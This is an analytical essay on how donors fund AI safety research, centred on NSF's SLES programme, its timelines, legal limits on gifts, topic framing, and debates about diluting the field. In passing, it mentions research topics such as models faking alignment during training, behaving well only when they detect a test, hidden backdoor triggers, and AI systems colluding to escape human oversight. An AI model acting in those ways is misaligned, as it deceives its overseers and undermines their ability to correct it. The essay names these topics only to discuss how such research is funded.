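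Few of the winners seem to have published the dates of their awards. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, reproduces a university notice about two grants that Huan Sun, a computer scientist, won from the call. The notice is dated 2 September 2025, 140 days after the call closed, which is not much less than the SLES figure. But it doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy met its goal, because Sun may have applied well before the closing date, or as late as July under the rules for late and revised applications, and universities often publicise grants long after they win them.

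### Why did both government schemes take five months?

SLES and the British Alignment Project each took a little over five months from first deadline to announcement, although they chose their winners in very different ways. The Alignment Project had planned to be much faster, so the similar timing doesn't show that governments need five months.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* gives the original timetable. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and the institute planned to decide eight to ten weeks later, between 5 and 19 November, after both stages of review.

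The first public sign of the results did not come until 10 February 2026, when the ELLIS Institute (2026), a German AI research centre, announced that three of its researchers had won a two-year grant to study whether AI models can tell when people are testing them. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI research centre, announced two more awards on 19 February. If AISI kept to its timetable, the winners kept the news quiet for nearly three months, but AISI may have told them later, in December or January.

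Uncertain funding is a likely cause of the delay. In November, when AISI was due to decide, Irving was still appealing for donors, and AISI would have struggled to notify all the winners before it knew how many it could afford. The coalition's structure may have added to the delay, because AISI's grant agreement is standard and non-negotiable but other funders may use different terms. Ministers and companies may also have wanted to announce the new donations and the awards together.

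A private competition helps separate these causes. OpenAI's fellowship for outside safety researchers closed to applicants on 3 May 2026 and promised answers by 25 July, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). OpenAI had no public money to account for, but still allowed about 12 weeks for decisions. AISI's plan was similar, at eight to ten weeks. The OpenAI fellows would start on 14 September, more than four months after the deadline.

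So any large competition probably needs two to three months to read applications, question the best applicants and choose. The government schemes took two or three months longer. In NSF's case, this was probably partly because it had to collect reviews from busy outsiders and pass each recommendation through a division director and then a separate grants office. A foundation can skip most of that. It also doesn't have to give applicants three months' notice of a deadline, although researchers who teach may be glad of the time.

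AISI tried to save time after the decision. Winners had a week to sign the agreement and were to hold a first project meeting within two weeks of signing. In exceptional cases, AISI would consider making one payment in advance instead of in arrears. This could matter a lot to a small non-profit that can't pay salaries until the money arrives.

### NSF's record on decision times

NSF's six-month goal covers only the time until the division director acts, and the grants office needs more time after that. The first SLES round took 158 days including the grants office's work, which was quick for NSF.

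From fiscal 2021 to 2024, NSF took an average of 5.6 to 5.9 months to decide on a proposal. In 2025 the average rose to 6.5 months, and the share of proposals it decided within 182 days fell to 55 per cent, from between 65 and 70 per cent. NSF met its target for that share only once in those years, in 2023, after lowering the target from 75 to 70 per cent.

NSF's *FY 2024 Annual Performance Report* offers a reason for the miss in 2024. NSF had less money than the year before and did not finish its spending plan until August, near the end of the fiscal year, so staff may have put off decisions until they knew what they could pay for. The second SLES round was under way then, and its six months ended in mid-July. There is no evidence that the late plan delayed it, but a programme that relies on an agency for three-quarters of its money can easily be delayed this way, even if the donor has already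 paid.

NSF has since changed its formal target, which from fiscal 2026 is an average of six months to a decision. It could meet this by answering half its applicants after three months and the other half after nine. Cobb reports that in February 2026 NSF's chief management officer described a more demanding aim to the National Science Board, which is to give 75 per cent of applicants a decision within six months. NSF would have to improve a great deal to reach that with about two-thirds of the staff it had a year earlier.

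These figures also combine rejections with awards, and successful applicants may wait longer. Agarwal (2026), in *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*, quotes an official at one American university who put the average wait for its successful NSF proposals at 395 days. Proposals still in review had been waiting an average of 207 days. That university may be unusual, and Agarwal works for an association of research universities that wants Congress to make NSF pay out faster. Still, a donor planning a new programme with NSF today should allow a year after the deadline, though the wait may be only five months.

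NSF tracks how long its decisions take partly because a very short review might be a poor one. An agency that wants five careful reviews of a proposal instead of two will usually have to wait longer to get them all.

### What delay costs in this subject

Purdue's SLES award runs from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2027. In its first year, OpenAI released o1, o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic released Claude 4, and DeepSeek released R1. Open Philanthropy had written in its 2025 call that the most capable AI system in history might appear several times that year, "each a few weeks or months apart".

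The delay did little harm to Purdue's project, which tests the software of self-driving cars. It mattered more for the Illinois project on language models, from the same round. Zhao and Zhang had to apply by January 2024, about eight months before the public could use an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They could not have included a detailed plan for studying it. Their plan to measure whether a chatbot gives consistent answers still makes sense for such a model, but safety researchers soon had new questions, such as whether the written reasoning shows how the model really reached its answer, and whether a monitor could read it to catch bad behaviour.

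Researchers can adapt once they have the money, as the Southern California team did when it expanded from robots to image generators. A three-year award is therefore less rigid than its title suggests. The wait before the award probably does more harm than that rigidity, because a team without money can't do much, including change direction.

The wait matters more to donors who think there is less time to solve the problem. A 16-month wait uses up 13 per cent of the time available if useful safety research can be done at any time in the next ten years, but 44 per cent if the important decisions about advanced AI will come within three years. Donors who expect rapid progress have good reason to dislike the agency route for the delay alone, even if they think highly of NSF's reviewers.

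Labs can also lose staff when the timing of funding is uncertain. Agarwal describes a researcher who heard from NSF that two proposals would receive funding in spring 2025. The grants never came, and the researcher had to let go of a senior postdoc and a full-time staff member. In AI safety, someone let go like this might well take a job at an AI company and not come back.

### The case for long awards

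Some of the most valuable safety research can't be done in six months. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its 2025 call that basic research often takes years or decades to produce practical techniques, but thought there might still be time for it to help. Some research also stays relevant as models change. Harvard's proof that strong watermarking is impossible under certain assumptions will apply to next year's models if they meet those assumptions.

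Training researchers also takes time. An American doctorate usually takes five years or more, and a professor with only one year of funding will hesitate to take on a student. Universities mostly admit doctoral students once a year, in the autumn, so a professor who heard about an SLES award in October 2023 might not have had a new student until the following autumn. A direct grant that arrived in October would have led to the same delay. The ELLIS Institute's two-year grant pays for five full-time researchers, who would be harder to recruit for a six-month project.

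These are good reasons for an award to last three years, but not for a long wait before it starts. A foundation could review a proposal in two months and then pay for four years of work. But Open Philanthropy, in its call, and the Alignment Project both expected most projects to last two years or less, so SLES offered academics longer awards than the faster funders usually did.

NSF may make its awards even more secure. According to *National Science Board Convenes* (2026), a report from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, NSF is considering "front-loading", or paying out more of an award at the start. Researchers could then hire with more confidence, but NSF would have less uncommitted money for studying unexpected questions raised by new kinds of model.

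## How much say over topics does the donor give up?

A donor can't legally restrict a gift to NSF to one topic, except to pay for a prize. It can get nearly the same result by helping NSF decide what research its call for proposals will cover. Once NSF has published the call, the donor has little influence.

### What the law allows

NSF's gift authority, its power to accept and spend donated money, comes from one clause in the U.S. Code's *General authority of Foundation*. NSF may use a donation only if the donor gives it "without restriction", except that the money must serve "one or more of the general purposes of the Foundation". These very broad purposes include promoting the progress of science and advancing the nation's health and prosperity. A donor may therefore require NSF to spend a gift on science but, on a plain reading, not on a specific topic such as detecting deception in language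 models.

Congress added an exception in 2007 for prize competitions in basic research. A foundation could use it to offer, say, $1 million for the first method that reliably finds a hidden trigger in a language model. But the winner gets the money only after succeeding, so a professor who needs to hire a student first would have to find the salary elsewhere.

NSF reconciles this rule with donors' wishes by letting them help with the request for proposals. NSF's *TIP overview for Industry Partnership Summit* (2023), a set of slides for companies, describes an AI partnership in which several firms make "unrestricted donations" each year and have input into the request. SLES probably worked similarly, although neither side appears to have published the agreement.

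If NSF had spent Open Philanthropy's $5 million on something else, Open Philanthropy might have had no legal claim. Its main protection was that NSF wants more donations. NSF received $27.7 million in donations in fiscal 2023 and expected $40 million in each of the next two years. It also ended 2023 with $27.5 million in uncommitted donations, about a year's worth. A donor who can't attach conditions presumably can't set a binding deadline for spending the money either.

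### Why the donor has to act early

NSF now invites partners to create programmes "aligned with shared priorities", but the first document they sign may be vague. NSF's *Memorandum of Intent* (2026), a template for such agreements, covers only "broad areas of collaboration" and general guidelines. The two sides have to settle the details later. Most of these go in the solicitation, which sets out the topics, exclusions, grant sizes, required proposal sections and any extra review criteria.

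Once NSF publishes a call, applicants write their proposals to fit it and reviewers judge them against it, so NSF could hardly add a topic without being unfair to people who had already started writing. The SLES donors could only observe by that stage. A single call covered both rounds, so they had no scheduled opportunity to change the wording after seeing the first applications. By contrast, NSF issued new versions of its calls with Amazon and the Gates Foundation.

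A donor therefore needs to know what it wants before it has seen any proposals, and needs someone who can predict how an academic reviewer will interpret a sentence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report*, NSF created a Strategic Partnerships Hub in 2024 to simplify co-funding. The hub might shorten the legal work, but the donor will still have to negotiate the topics.

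### Reading the SLES call

NSF wrote that SLES built on the "joint goals" of the agency and its two donors. Nobody has published the drafts, so outsiders can't tell who asked for which sentence. Still, some phrases are much closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than to those of ordinary engineers.

The clearest example is "competently achieving unintended objectives". Most engineering failures become rarer as a system gets better at its job, but this one can get worse because a more capable system pursues the wrong objective more effectively. The introduction lists it as a "silent failure", along with overconfidence about unfamiliar data.

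NSF also invited methods for inspecting a model's "internal logic" to find behaviour that black-box testing would miss, and for repairing a model by changing that logic directly. In black-box testing, an engineer gives the model inputs and looks only at its outputs. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass, but an engineer who could read its internal activity might discover the problem.

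Both phrases come from the introduction, and the second is hedged: safety "may further require" such methods "in some instances". The section that tells applicants what they must do is different. It gives five examples of what safety can mean:

- robustness
- reliability amid uncertainty
- resilience to rare, extreme events
- safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings
- reliability when people make mistakes

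None of these is about a system's goals or what happens inside it. A team could still apply to study the inside of a model, but leaving the subject out did not put an application at a disadvantage. This may be one reason so few of the funded projects were about interpretability.

Other wording made the programme broader. NSF named healthcare, criminal justice, finance and self-driving machines as areas where learning-enabled systems need to be safe. A tool that predicts which hospital patients will get worse would fit, as would a bank's model for approving loans. The call also covers "foundational" systems that people later apply to many tasks, a fair description of large language models, though it never names them. A broad scope makes sense for NSF, which serves the whole of computer science and needs enough good applicants, but for a donor worried about advanced AI, each extra area adds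 competitors for the same 18 or so awards.

The call was narrower in one important respect, because it excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. NSF already had a cybersecurity programme, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, and may have wanted to avoid paying for the same research twice. But the exclusion made it risky to propose work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules.

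NSF also defined success for the programme as a whole as developers being able to explain informally why a system is safe to use in unpredictable environments, and to support the explanation with rigorous evidence that the system meets precise specifications. A researcher in formal methods would find this definition natural, but it does not specify which dangers matter most.

### Did the call exclude research that makes AI more powerful?

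AI safety researchers often worry that work presented as safety research will also speed up AI development. A method that makes chatbots better at following instructions can make them safer, but it also makes them more useful and easier to sell.

SLES excludes proposals that improve safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy. Relying on this exclusion, the person who announced SLES to AI safety researchers told them that work likely to advance AI capabilities in this way was explicitly out of scope.

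One reader objected that the sentence excludes much less than that. On this reading, it rules out only projects that make a system safer by making it more competent. It doesn't clearly rule out a project that improves a model's situational awareness (its knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it), or one that produces insights more useful for building stronger models than for making them safe.

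The objection is right about the text. NSF would reject a proposal to train an image classifier on more data so that it makes fewer mistakes and causes fewer accidents, because the safety benefit comes from accuracy. But a proposal for a tool to find out why a language model fails would be in scope because its purpose is safety, no matter how much the tool also helped developers train a more powerful model. The review criteria don't cover such side effects.

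If the donors wanted the stricter rule, they needed to get another requirement into the call, such as having applicants discuss how their results might speed up AI development. No public evidence shows whether they asked for one. NSF might have resisted, since its mission is to advance science and economic competitiveness, and most computer scientists see better AI as a benefit.

### The list that Open Philanthropy wrote alone

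Open Philanthropy's 2025 call gives an idea of what the donor wanted when it didn't have to negotiate. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, twice the planned total for SLES. It listed 21 research areas, starred its eight favourites, and said proposals in three others would have to meet a high bar.

The last column of the table is a judgement based on the wording of the SLES call.

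| Group of topics | Areas | Favourites | Example | Would it have fitted SLES? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | Planting a hidden trigger in a model to see whether safety training removes it | Doubtful, because of the exclusion of adversaries |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | Testing when a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training | Yes in subject, but hard to turn into a precise guarantee |
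| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | Using a model's internal activity to catch harmful actions | Yes |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | Estimating the chance of a failure too rare to find by sampling | Yes, very well |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | Thinking more clearly about the risks of very powerful AI | Mostly no, because there is no system to validate |

Half of Open Philanthropy's favourites were in adversarial machine learning, so the exclusion of adversaries could have ruled them out. NSF might still have accepted some of them. For example, Open Philanthropy was especially interested in harmful behaviour triggered by inputs that arise naturally, without an attacker. But NSF's reviewers might have rejected another favourite, testing whether AI systems could collude to escape human oversight, because it treats the AI itself as the adversary.

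The comparison is a little unfair to NSF. Open Philanthropy wrote its list two years later, when language models could do much more, and some of the topics barely existed in early 2023. It could also change the list whenever it liked, which is one advantage of a direct grant.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of 21 research areas was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and didn't claim that these were the most important. So a donor who keeps full control over topics is limited by what its own staff know. NSF's broader call could attract ideas that nobody at Open Philanthropy had thought of. Open Philanthropy partly allowed for this by expecting to fund some work outside its list.

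### Amazon and fairness in AI

In 2019 NSF and Amazon started a programme on fairness in AI, which studies problems such as software that works worse for some groups of people than others. The Intercept (2019) reported that the programme was worth $20 million. Amazon's share was $10 million, according to a Quartz article quoted in Currier's *Tech giants are seeking help on AI ethics* (2019). NSF's first call offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects (NSF, 2019). A later round had thirteen projects, according to Amazon Science, the company's research website.

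Amazon had even less access to the selection than the SLES donors. It could not observe the review or see the proposals. NSF agreed to give it only totals, such as the number of proposals submitted and the number that received each rating, plus the winners' names and budgets so that it could pay them. Amazon paid its share directly to the universities under its own agreements, so the rule on unrestricted gifts did not apply to that money. Amazon's researchers could advise a project only with its leaders' agreement and were not to "attempt to control or direct the research".

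Critics were not satisfied. The Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019) quotes Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, who argued in *Nature* that companies "cannot retain the power they have gained to frame research" on how their systems affect society. He wanted the public to pay for such research and wanted governments to make companies share their data with independent researchers.

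AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) printed NSF's emailed reply in full. NSF said that partnerships bring real-world problems to university researchers, that the results would be open to everyone, and that Amazon had no role in choosing the winners.

NSF's reply is a good answer to anyone who suspected Amazon of picking friendly professors, but it doesn't address Benkler's complaint, which was about how the partners frame the research when they write the call. The call's wording gives him some support. In it, the partners hoped for AI systems that are "readily accepted" and said that the funded projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems", which a company that sells AI would naturally want. NSF also expected a computer scientist to lead each project and required "computational innovation". A sociologist who wanted to ask whether the police should use facial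 recognition at all would have had to find a computer scientist to lead the project and a technical problem to solve.

There is no evidence that Amazon wrote those sentences. NSF has its own reasons to want the public to accept AI, including economic growth. In the same call, NSF also invited proofs that some definitions of fairness contradict each other, which could be awkward for a company that advertises its products as fair.

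### The Gates Foundation and small farms

The Gates Foundation's agriculture partnership with NSF, Basic Research to Enable Agricultural Development (BREAD), resembles SLES more closely. Each side promised $24 million over five years, according to ISAAA's *NSF, Gates Foundation Partner on AG Research* (2009). NSF wrote in a letter that the foundation's support came "through funding provided to NSF", so the gift clause presumably applied. NSF made 15 awards worth $20 million in the first year, according to Lab Manager's *NSF Provides $20 Million to Support 15 Projects Through BREAD Program*.

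The gift let NSF support work with scientists in developing countries through BREAD. NSF could normally pay only for research inside the United States, as Davis explained in the science news site SciDev.Net. It is therefore easier to see what the donation added to BREAD than to SLES, where NSF could have paid for everything itself.

The programme also had a much narrower purpose, despite the rule against restrictions. The first call, NSF's *Basic Research to Enable Agricultural Development* (2009), required every proposal to make a "clear and well-defined connection" to smallholder farming in the developing world. NSF warned applicants not to use BREAD for the sort of fundamental research it already supported elsewhere, and the SLES call has no equivalent warning. If reviewers enforce such a warning, it helps stop an agency from spending a gift on work it would have funded anyway.

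NSF's *FAQs Basic Research to Enable Agricultural Development (BREAD)* (2009) used pairs of examples to explain which projects fit BREAD. A study of all the genes involved in a plant's defence against disease belonged in another NSF programme, but a plan to use that knowledge against a disease of an important crop in poor countries might suit BREAD. BREAD would not pay for a project to identify every gene that controls seed size, but it might pay for one to enlarge the seeds of a crop that poor farmers depend on.

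The SLES donors could have asked NSF for something similar, such as a requirement that each team explain how its results would help with systems that pursue unintended objectives. The Penn team with the kitchen robot could have answered easily, since a robot that spills boiling water because it is rewarded for speed is a simple example of the problem. A team that tests self-driving car software would have found the question harder.

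Neither the first BREAD call nor the 2015 one gives the Gates Foundation any role in reviewing proposals or choosing winners. By 2015, though, NSF had put relevance to agriculture in developing countries into the name of a review criterion, with "specific emphasis on smallholder farmers". Reviewers therefore now had to consider the foundation's main interest for every proposal.

| | SLES | Fairness in AI | BREAD |
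|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's share | $5 million of $20 million | $10 million of $20 million | $24 million of $48 million |
| Who paid the donor's share to universities? | NSF | Amazon | NSF |
| What could the donor see of the review? | Proposals, summaries and anonymous reviews | Totals only | Not stated in the calls |
| Did proposals have to serve the donor's particular aim? | Only safety in general | Fairness, with technical innovation | Yes, small farms in poor countries |

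Criticism of BREAD itself is hard to find, but people have argued about the foundation's wider role in farm research. Devex's *Gates Foundation’s agricultural research role draws cheers, raises concerns* cites a newspaper report on the foundation's grants of up to $270 million to a group of international research centres. Some people were delighted at the prospect of solving the world's food problems, while others feared that the foundation would open Africa to agribusiness at the expense of the poor. BREAD could provoke a similar complaint because it excluded economics and the social sciences. A researcher who thought that farmers were poor because they lacked land rights or market access could not apply.

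### Private money and public science

If NSF would otherwise have spent nothing on AI safety, the $5 million gift for SLES moved $15 million of public money away from other research. No voter or member of Congress chose that change, and the researchers in other fields who lost funding because of it will never know that they did.

This objection is strongest when the gift works best for the donor. A donor that claims credit for attracting $15 million in public money can't also say it had no effect on public priorities. If NSF would have funded the same research anyway, the gift had little effect on those priorities because it achieved very little.

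Defenders can reply that NSF was free to refuse. The sums are also small. NSF's planned share of SLES was about $7.5 million a year, less than 0.1% of its annual budget, and even $40 million a year in donations from all sources would be less than 0.5%. The terms were public, so anyone could read and complain about the call, as Benkler did about Amazon's.

Open Philanthropy also had no AI product to sell, so it had less to gain from a favourable result than Amazon did. But a donor without a commercial motive can still influence how a subject is framed. Some researchers think biased or unreliable software is a more urgent problem than AI systems that pursue their own goals, and they might reasonably object if a wealthy foundation persuaded a public agency to take the other side. The SLES call partly addresses this objection because it was broad enough to also include research on criminal justice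 and healthcare, though its breadth annoyed people who wanted a narrower programme.

Critics of private influence over public budgets should object less to direct grants, because these spend only the donor's money. However, direct grants let the donor choose the winners as well as the topics. Benkler's solution, more public funding without private partners, would avoid both problems, but it would have meant waiting for NSF to decide to fund AI safety.

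### What it costs to move a scientist

The best argument for letting a donor influence research topics is that scientists rarely change direction without a strong reason. According to LSE's *Scientist-led or mission-oriented* (2019), funding agencies had long assumed that researchers would adjust their work to suit a targeted call, but nobody knew how much they did or what it cost.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much extra grant money makes up for a less familiar topic when scientists decide whether to apply. It used 453 calls that NIH, the medical research agency, made between 2006 and 2009 for research on particular diseases, methods or groups of patients. It compared the topic of each call with scientists' earlier publications. Scientists are more likely to apply when a call is close to their past work and when it offers more money. Myers based the estimate on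 the relative size of these two effects, allowing for the competition that scientists expect from each other.

An earlier version of the study found that changing a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation takes four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), calls a change of that size "a qualitatively small difference".

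These figures imply a starting grant of about $333,000 a year, a third of $1 million. SLES grants were about that size, at up to $270,000 a year for smaller projects and $375,000 for larger ones. If the medical figures applied to computer science, SLES paid roughly the normal price for research and nothing extra for changing subject. Moving each team by one standard deviation would have cost about $1.33 million a year, or $4 million over three years, so the $20 million would have paid for five projects instead of 20.

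A call offering ordinary-sized grants will therefore mostly attract people whose work is already close to its topic, and the wording determines who they are. SLES asked for precise specifications and rigorous evidence, and it attracted many researchers from control theory and formal methods, who were already producing both. A narrower call would have suited Open Philanthropy's concerns better. But few American professors worked on deceptive AI in 2023, so it might not have attracted enough good proposals for two rounds.

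The 2018 abstract described the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as "quite similar" at existing levels. By 2020 Myers was slightly more positive about targeted grants, concluding that their extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for them. An agency can therefore steer research without necessarily wasting money, though this doesn't show that a donor would choose better topics than the agency.

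It may also take less money to persuade computer scientists to change topics than medical researchers. Someone who has spent ten years breeding a particular strain of mouse has more to lose by changing subject than someone who works with software. Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2025 call that it had seen many researchers switch to AI safety and do valuable work, although it was trying to encourage applications.

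Scientists are probably easiest to influence before they have settled on a subject. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered money to set up academic laboratories to new professors and people still looking for a professor's job. SLES funded only particular projects and required a university or non-profit organisation to submit the proposal, so someone without a post at one had no obvious way to lead a project.

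## Does an agency's name attract new researchers or dilute the field?

SLES seems to have neither attracted many new researchers nor diluted the field much. Most of its grant winners came from fields that had studied the safety of machines for years, and they largely continued that work with NSF's money. NSF's name is respected inside universities, but there is little evidence that it drew established academics towards the problems that worried Open Philanthropy.

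### What an NSF award is worth to a professor

When a university considers a professor for promotion, most of the people who vote on it work in other fields. Few of them could judge a paper on deceptive language models, but they all know NSF and how hard its grants are to win. A grant of the same size from a foundation they have never heard of might impress them less. NSF grants also normally cover a university's negotiated indirect costs, so administrators have their own reason to want them.

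The evidence that this happened with SLES is anecdotal. Naira Hovakimyan, who leads the project on aircraft and cars, called the award "very prestigious", according to Illinois MechSE. Nikolai Matni, who leads one of the two Penn projects, described being in the first batch as "a privilege and an honor", and the GRASP Lab stressed that NSF had chosen only 11 projects nationwide. But these statements come from university publicity, where winners are likely to praise an award whatever its reputation.

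There is somewhat better evidence for NSF awards in general. NSF's CAREER awards go to academics who don't yet have tenure. Sharon Li, who leads Wisconsin's SLES project, won one in 2023, and her department published an article about it, *CS Professor Sharon Li wins NSF CAREER award* (UW–Madison, 2023). When she won a fellowship for promising young scientists two years later, *Sharon Li receives 2025 Sloan Fellowship* (UW–Madison, 2025) listed the CAREER award first among her other honours. However, CAREER awards are a well-known distinction, while SLES was new and ended after two rounds.

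The money may have mattered more to students than the prestige did to professors. If two-thirds of the $20 million was left after indirect costs, and half of that went to doctoral students at $60,000 each per year, it would fund about 37 students for three years. The half share and the $60,000 are guesses, chosen to show the scale. Some of these students will write their theses on safety and may work on it for decades, but nobody seems to have published a count.

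An NSF call also reaches people who don't follow AI safety. University research offices forward NSF calls to departments, so a control theorist who had never heard of Open Philanthropy could have received the SLES call by email. The number of applicants would be the best measure of this reach, because even unsuccessful applicants had to spend weeks thinking about what would make their system safe. NSF doesn't appear to have published that number.

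NSF can also bring people together. About 80 people took part in the 2025 workshop, many of them from outside the SLES teams. The ASSET Center listed a poster called "Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots", a subject that needs both roboticists and people who study chatbots.

### The debate before SLES

On 20 January 2022, more than a year before SLES opened, Murphy (2022) used *Action* to ask readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to help persuade NSF to fund AI safety. The appeal concerned NSF's Convergence Accelerator, which was asking the public to suggest topics for 2023. SLES is a separate programme, as a commenter on *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* later worked out, but most of the arguments apply to both.

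The idea came from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher whose work had benefited from a similar campaign. By her account, a group of grantees had sent NSF coordinated suggestions, and NSF had then picked disinformation as one of its two topics for 2021. This led to $9 million in federal funding and many later opportunities for the winners. She thought even an unsuccessful campaign might persuade NSF's programme managers to take AI safety more seriously.

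Supporters cared about status at least as much as money. On the forum LessWrong, where Murphy also posted *Action*, one commenter called NSF grants "a credential of sorts" and expected the change in the field's status to matter more than the extra money. Policymakers might pay more attention to research that people outside the AI safety community found credible. Another commenter complained that the community worried too much about bad incentives in universities and too little about the shortage of clever people working on the problem.

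The most detailed criticism came from a forum member who writes as Larks. Larks argued that at least four groups of donors already had plenty of money for AI safety but struggled to find enough good applicants. These donors used specialists to choose projects and paid quickly, while NSF was slow and its reviewers might have impressive qualifications but a poor understanding of the problem. Larks expected the best safety researchers to take private money, leaving NSF to fund academics in related fields who could "reframe their research" as safety. Larks thought this would dilute the field, and that the same had happened to AI ethics.

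Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought NSF's involvement would probably do more harm than good. He had talked to several people in AI safety and effective altruism who had taken government grants, and believed they all regretted it because the money had distorted their research. He also worried that prestigious research on the dangers of very powerful AI might encourage countries to race to build it.

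Murphy accepted that NSF would waste some money but thought the chance of good research was worth it. The government already had some familiarity with the topic, since a 2019 federal plan for AI research discussed long-term safety and systems with wrongly specified goals. As a compromise, Murphy suggested that supporters could ask NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Murphy chose this field because most alignment researchers agreed that it was useful and it was concrete enough to be hard to dilute.

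A commenter on LessWrong raised a different danger, which could arise even if every funded project was good. Universities might adopt the current way of thinking about AI safety and build careers around it, which would slow the spread of a better approach if someone outside academia found one a year later. The commenter put the chance of something like this at 6 per cent or more. Another commenter feared that NSF might fund harmful research, and compared this with government grants for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

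Larks and Murphy also disagreed about how long private money would remain plentiful. Larks pointed out that the Convergence Accelerator's budget was only $12.5 million, and that private donors could provide even $170 million, 2 per cent of NSF's annual spending, if there were enough good proposals. Habryka saw no substantial chance that private money would stop being plentiful within a few years. That forecast looks too confident now, since by November 2025 the British Alignment Project had more promising proposals than it could fund. AI safety had many more applicants by then, which weakens the argument that NSF's money could add nothing.

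### Who was right about SLES?

Larks was largely right that established academics in related fields would win funding. Saying that they relabelled old work to get the money is a stronger charge, and many of them had no need to relabel anything because their fields already called this work safety.

Control theorists have long had their own definition of a safe system. They choose a set of acceptable states, such as all the positions in which a drone is clear of the floor and ceiling, and try to prove that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. If *S* is the set and *x*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, then *x*(0) ∈ *S* must imply *x*(*t*) ∈ *S* for every later *t*. This definition is sensible for a drone, and researchers didn't develop it to attract Open Philanthropy funding. In September 2022, five months before the SLES call, NSF held a two-day online meeting on safety and trust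 in AI-enabled systems, with a focus on formal methods, according to CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* (2022).

The best test for relabelling would compare everything the first-round leaders published before 2023 with everything they have published since, but nobody seems to have done this. A smaller check covers the grants and talks of four researchers on three of the 11 projects. A researcher counts as already working on safety if they had sought or won money to make learning systems safe before the SLES call appeared on 27 February 2023.

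Li passes, because the CAREER project, "Foundations of Human-Centered Machine Learning in the Wild", already aimed at "safe, adaptive, and long-term beneficial" learning algorithms. NSF announced that award in mid-2023, but CAREER proposals are normally due the previous July, and Li's group already had other funding for safe AI research by November 2022. The SLES project has almost the same title, with "Safety-Aware Learning" in place of "Human-Centered Machine Learning". Since safety was a stated aim of the earlier project, the change of title does not by itself show relabelling.

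Matni and George Pappas, who share a Penn project, also pass. *Robust Learning for Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Matni, Pappas and Daniilidis, 2024) describes an earlier NSF award on whether machine learning is suitable for controlling machines when a mistake could be dangerous. The award number begins with 20, which suggests that they applied in fiscal 2020.

Dinesh Jayaraman, who works on Penn's kitchen robot, is the most likely newcomer of the four. In his five-minute talk, *Specification-Guided Safety for Vision-Based Robot Learners*, Jayaraman (2025) mainly presented a way to teach robots long tasks. He listed safety constraints, stress tests and tests on real robots as future work, under the heading "Towards NSF SafeAI". The work was a reasonable place to start, because a robot can't follow rules about what to avoid until researchers have a language for writing them. A sceptic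 could still call it ordinary robotics with "safety" in the title, though such a short talk leaves out a lot.

So three of the four were already working on safety, broadly defined, and the fourth may have moved towards it. The sample is small and includes two people on one project, so we can't infer much from it about the other eight teams.

A second check covers more people but tests only whether the award drew anyone towards generative AI. Eleven members of first-round teams gave talks at the 2025 workshop, 16 months after NSF announced the awards. Nine came from projects that were not about generative models, and none of their talk titles mentioned language models or image generators. Titles are a crude guide, though, and the speakers were there to report on their SLES projects. In the second round, the Southern California team did branch out from robots to image generators, so some movement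 is possible.

The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* (2025) provides the strongest evidence for Larks's worry. It calls the need for safe robots and control systems "the catalyst" for SLES, and describes the programme's purpose as improving the safety of autonomous systems that use learning algorithms. Within two years, the researchers' account of why SLES existed left out the donor's concern with advanced AI. Larks had wanted confidence that the idea would reach NSF's grantmakers intact, but it seems not to have reached many of the grantees.

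There is less support for Habryka's prediction of regret. No SLES winner appears to have said publicly that NSF distorted their research. A professor who hopes for another NSF grant has good reason to keep quiet, but researchers from control theory may also not have felt any distortion, because SLES called for the kind of proofs and tests they already produced. Researchers who wanted to study something harder to specify are the most likely to feel it.

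### What happened to nanotechnology

Habryka cited nanotechnology as a field that government money had derailed. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularized the word with *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book about molecule-sized machines that could build things atom by atom and copy themselves. Drexler and his supporters also warned that such machines might run out of control. Like many people in AI safety, they were trying to prepare for a powerful technology that didn't exist yet.

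Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced what followed, using 16 interviews and thousands of pages of newsletters, press reports and congressional hearings. Chemists and physicists took up the word "nanotechnology" in the 1990s but defined it by size, so that research on almost anything between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) could count. They borrowed some of Drexler's excitement when they asked the government for money. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that the subject was also a way to get Congress interested in physics and engineering when medical research was getting most of the new money.

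President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Congress provided about $20.9 billion for nanotechnology between fiscal 2001 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. American universities had about a dozen nanotechnology centres in 2000, and within a few years almost every major university with natural sciences had a centre or programme.

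Drexler's group, the Foresight Institute, received none of the government's money. The scientists who did receive it had to reassure a public frightened of runaway machines, and several of them attacked Drexler's ideas as fantasy. They wanted to discuss nearer-term risks, such as whether tiny particles are toxic. By 2005 the institute was also playing down self-copying machines so that people would take it seriously. This part of the story should worry AI safety researchers most, because the founders first lost control of what "nanotechnology" meant and then softened their own message.

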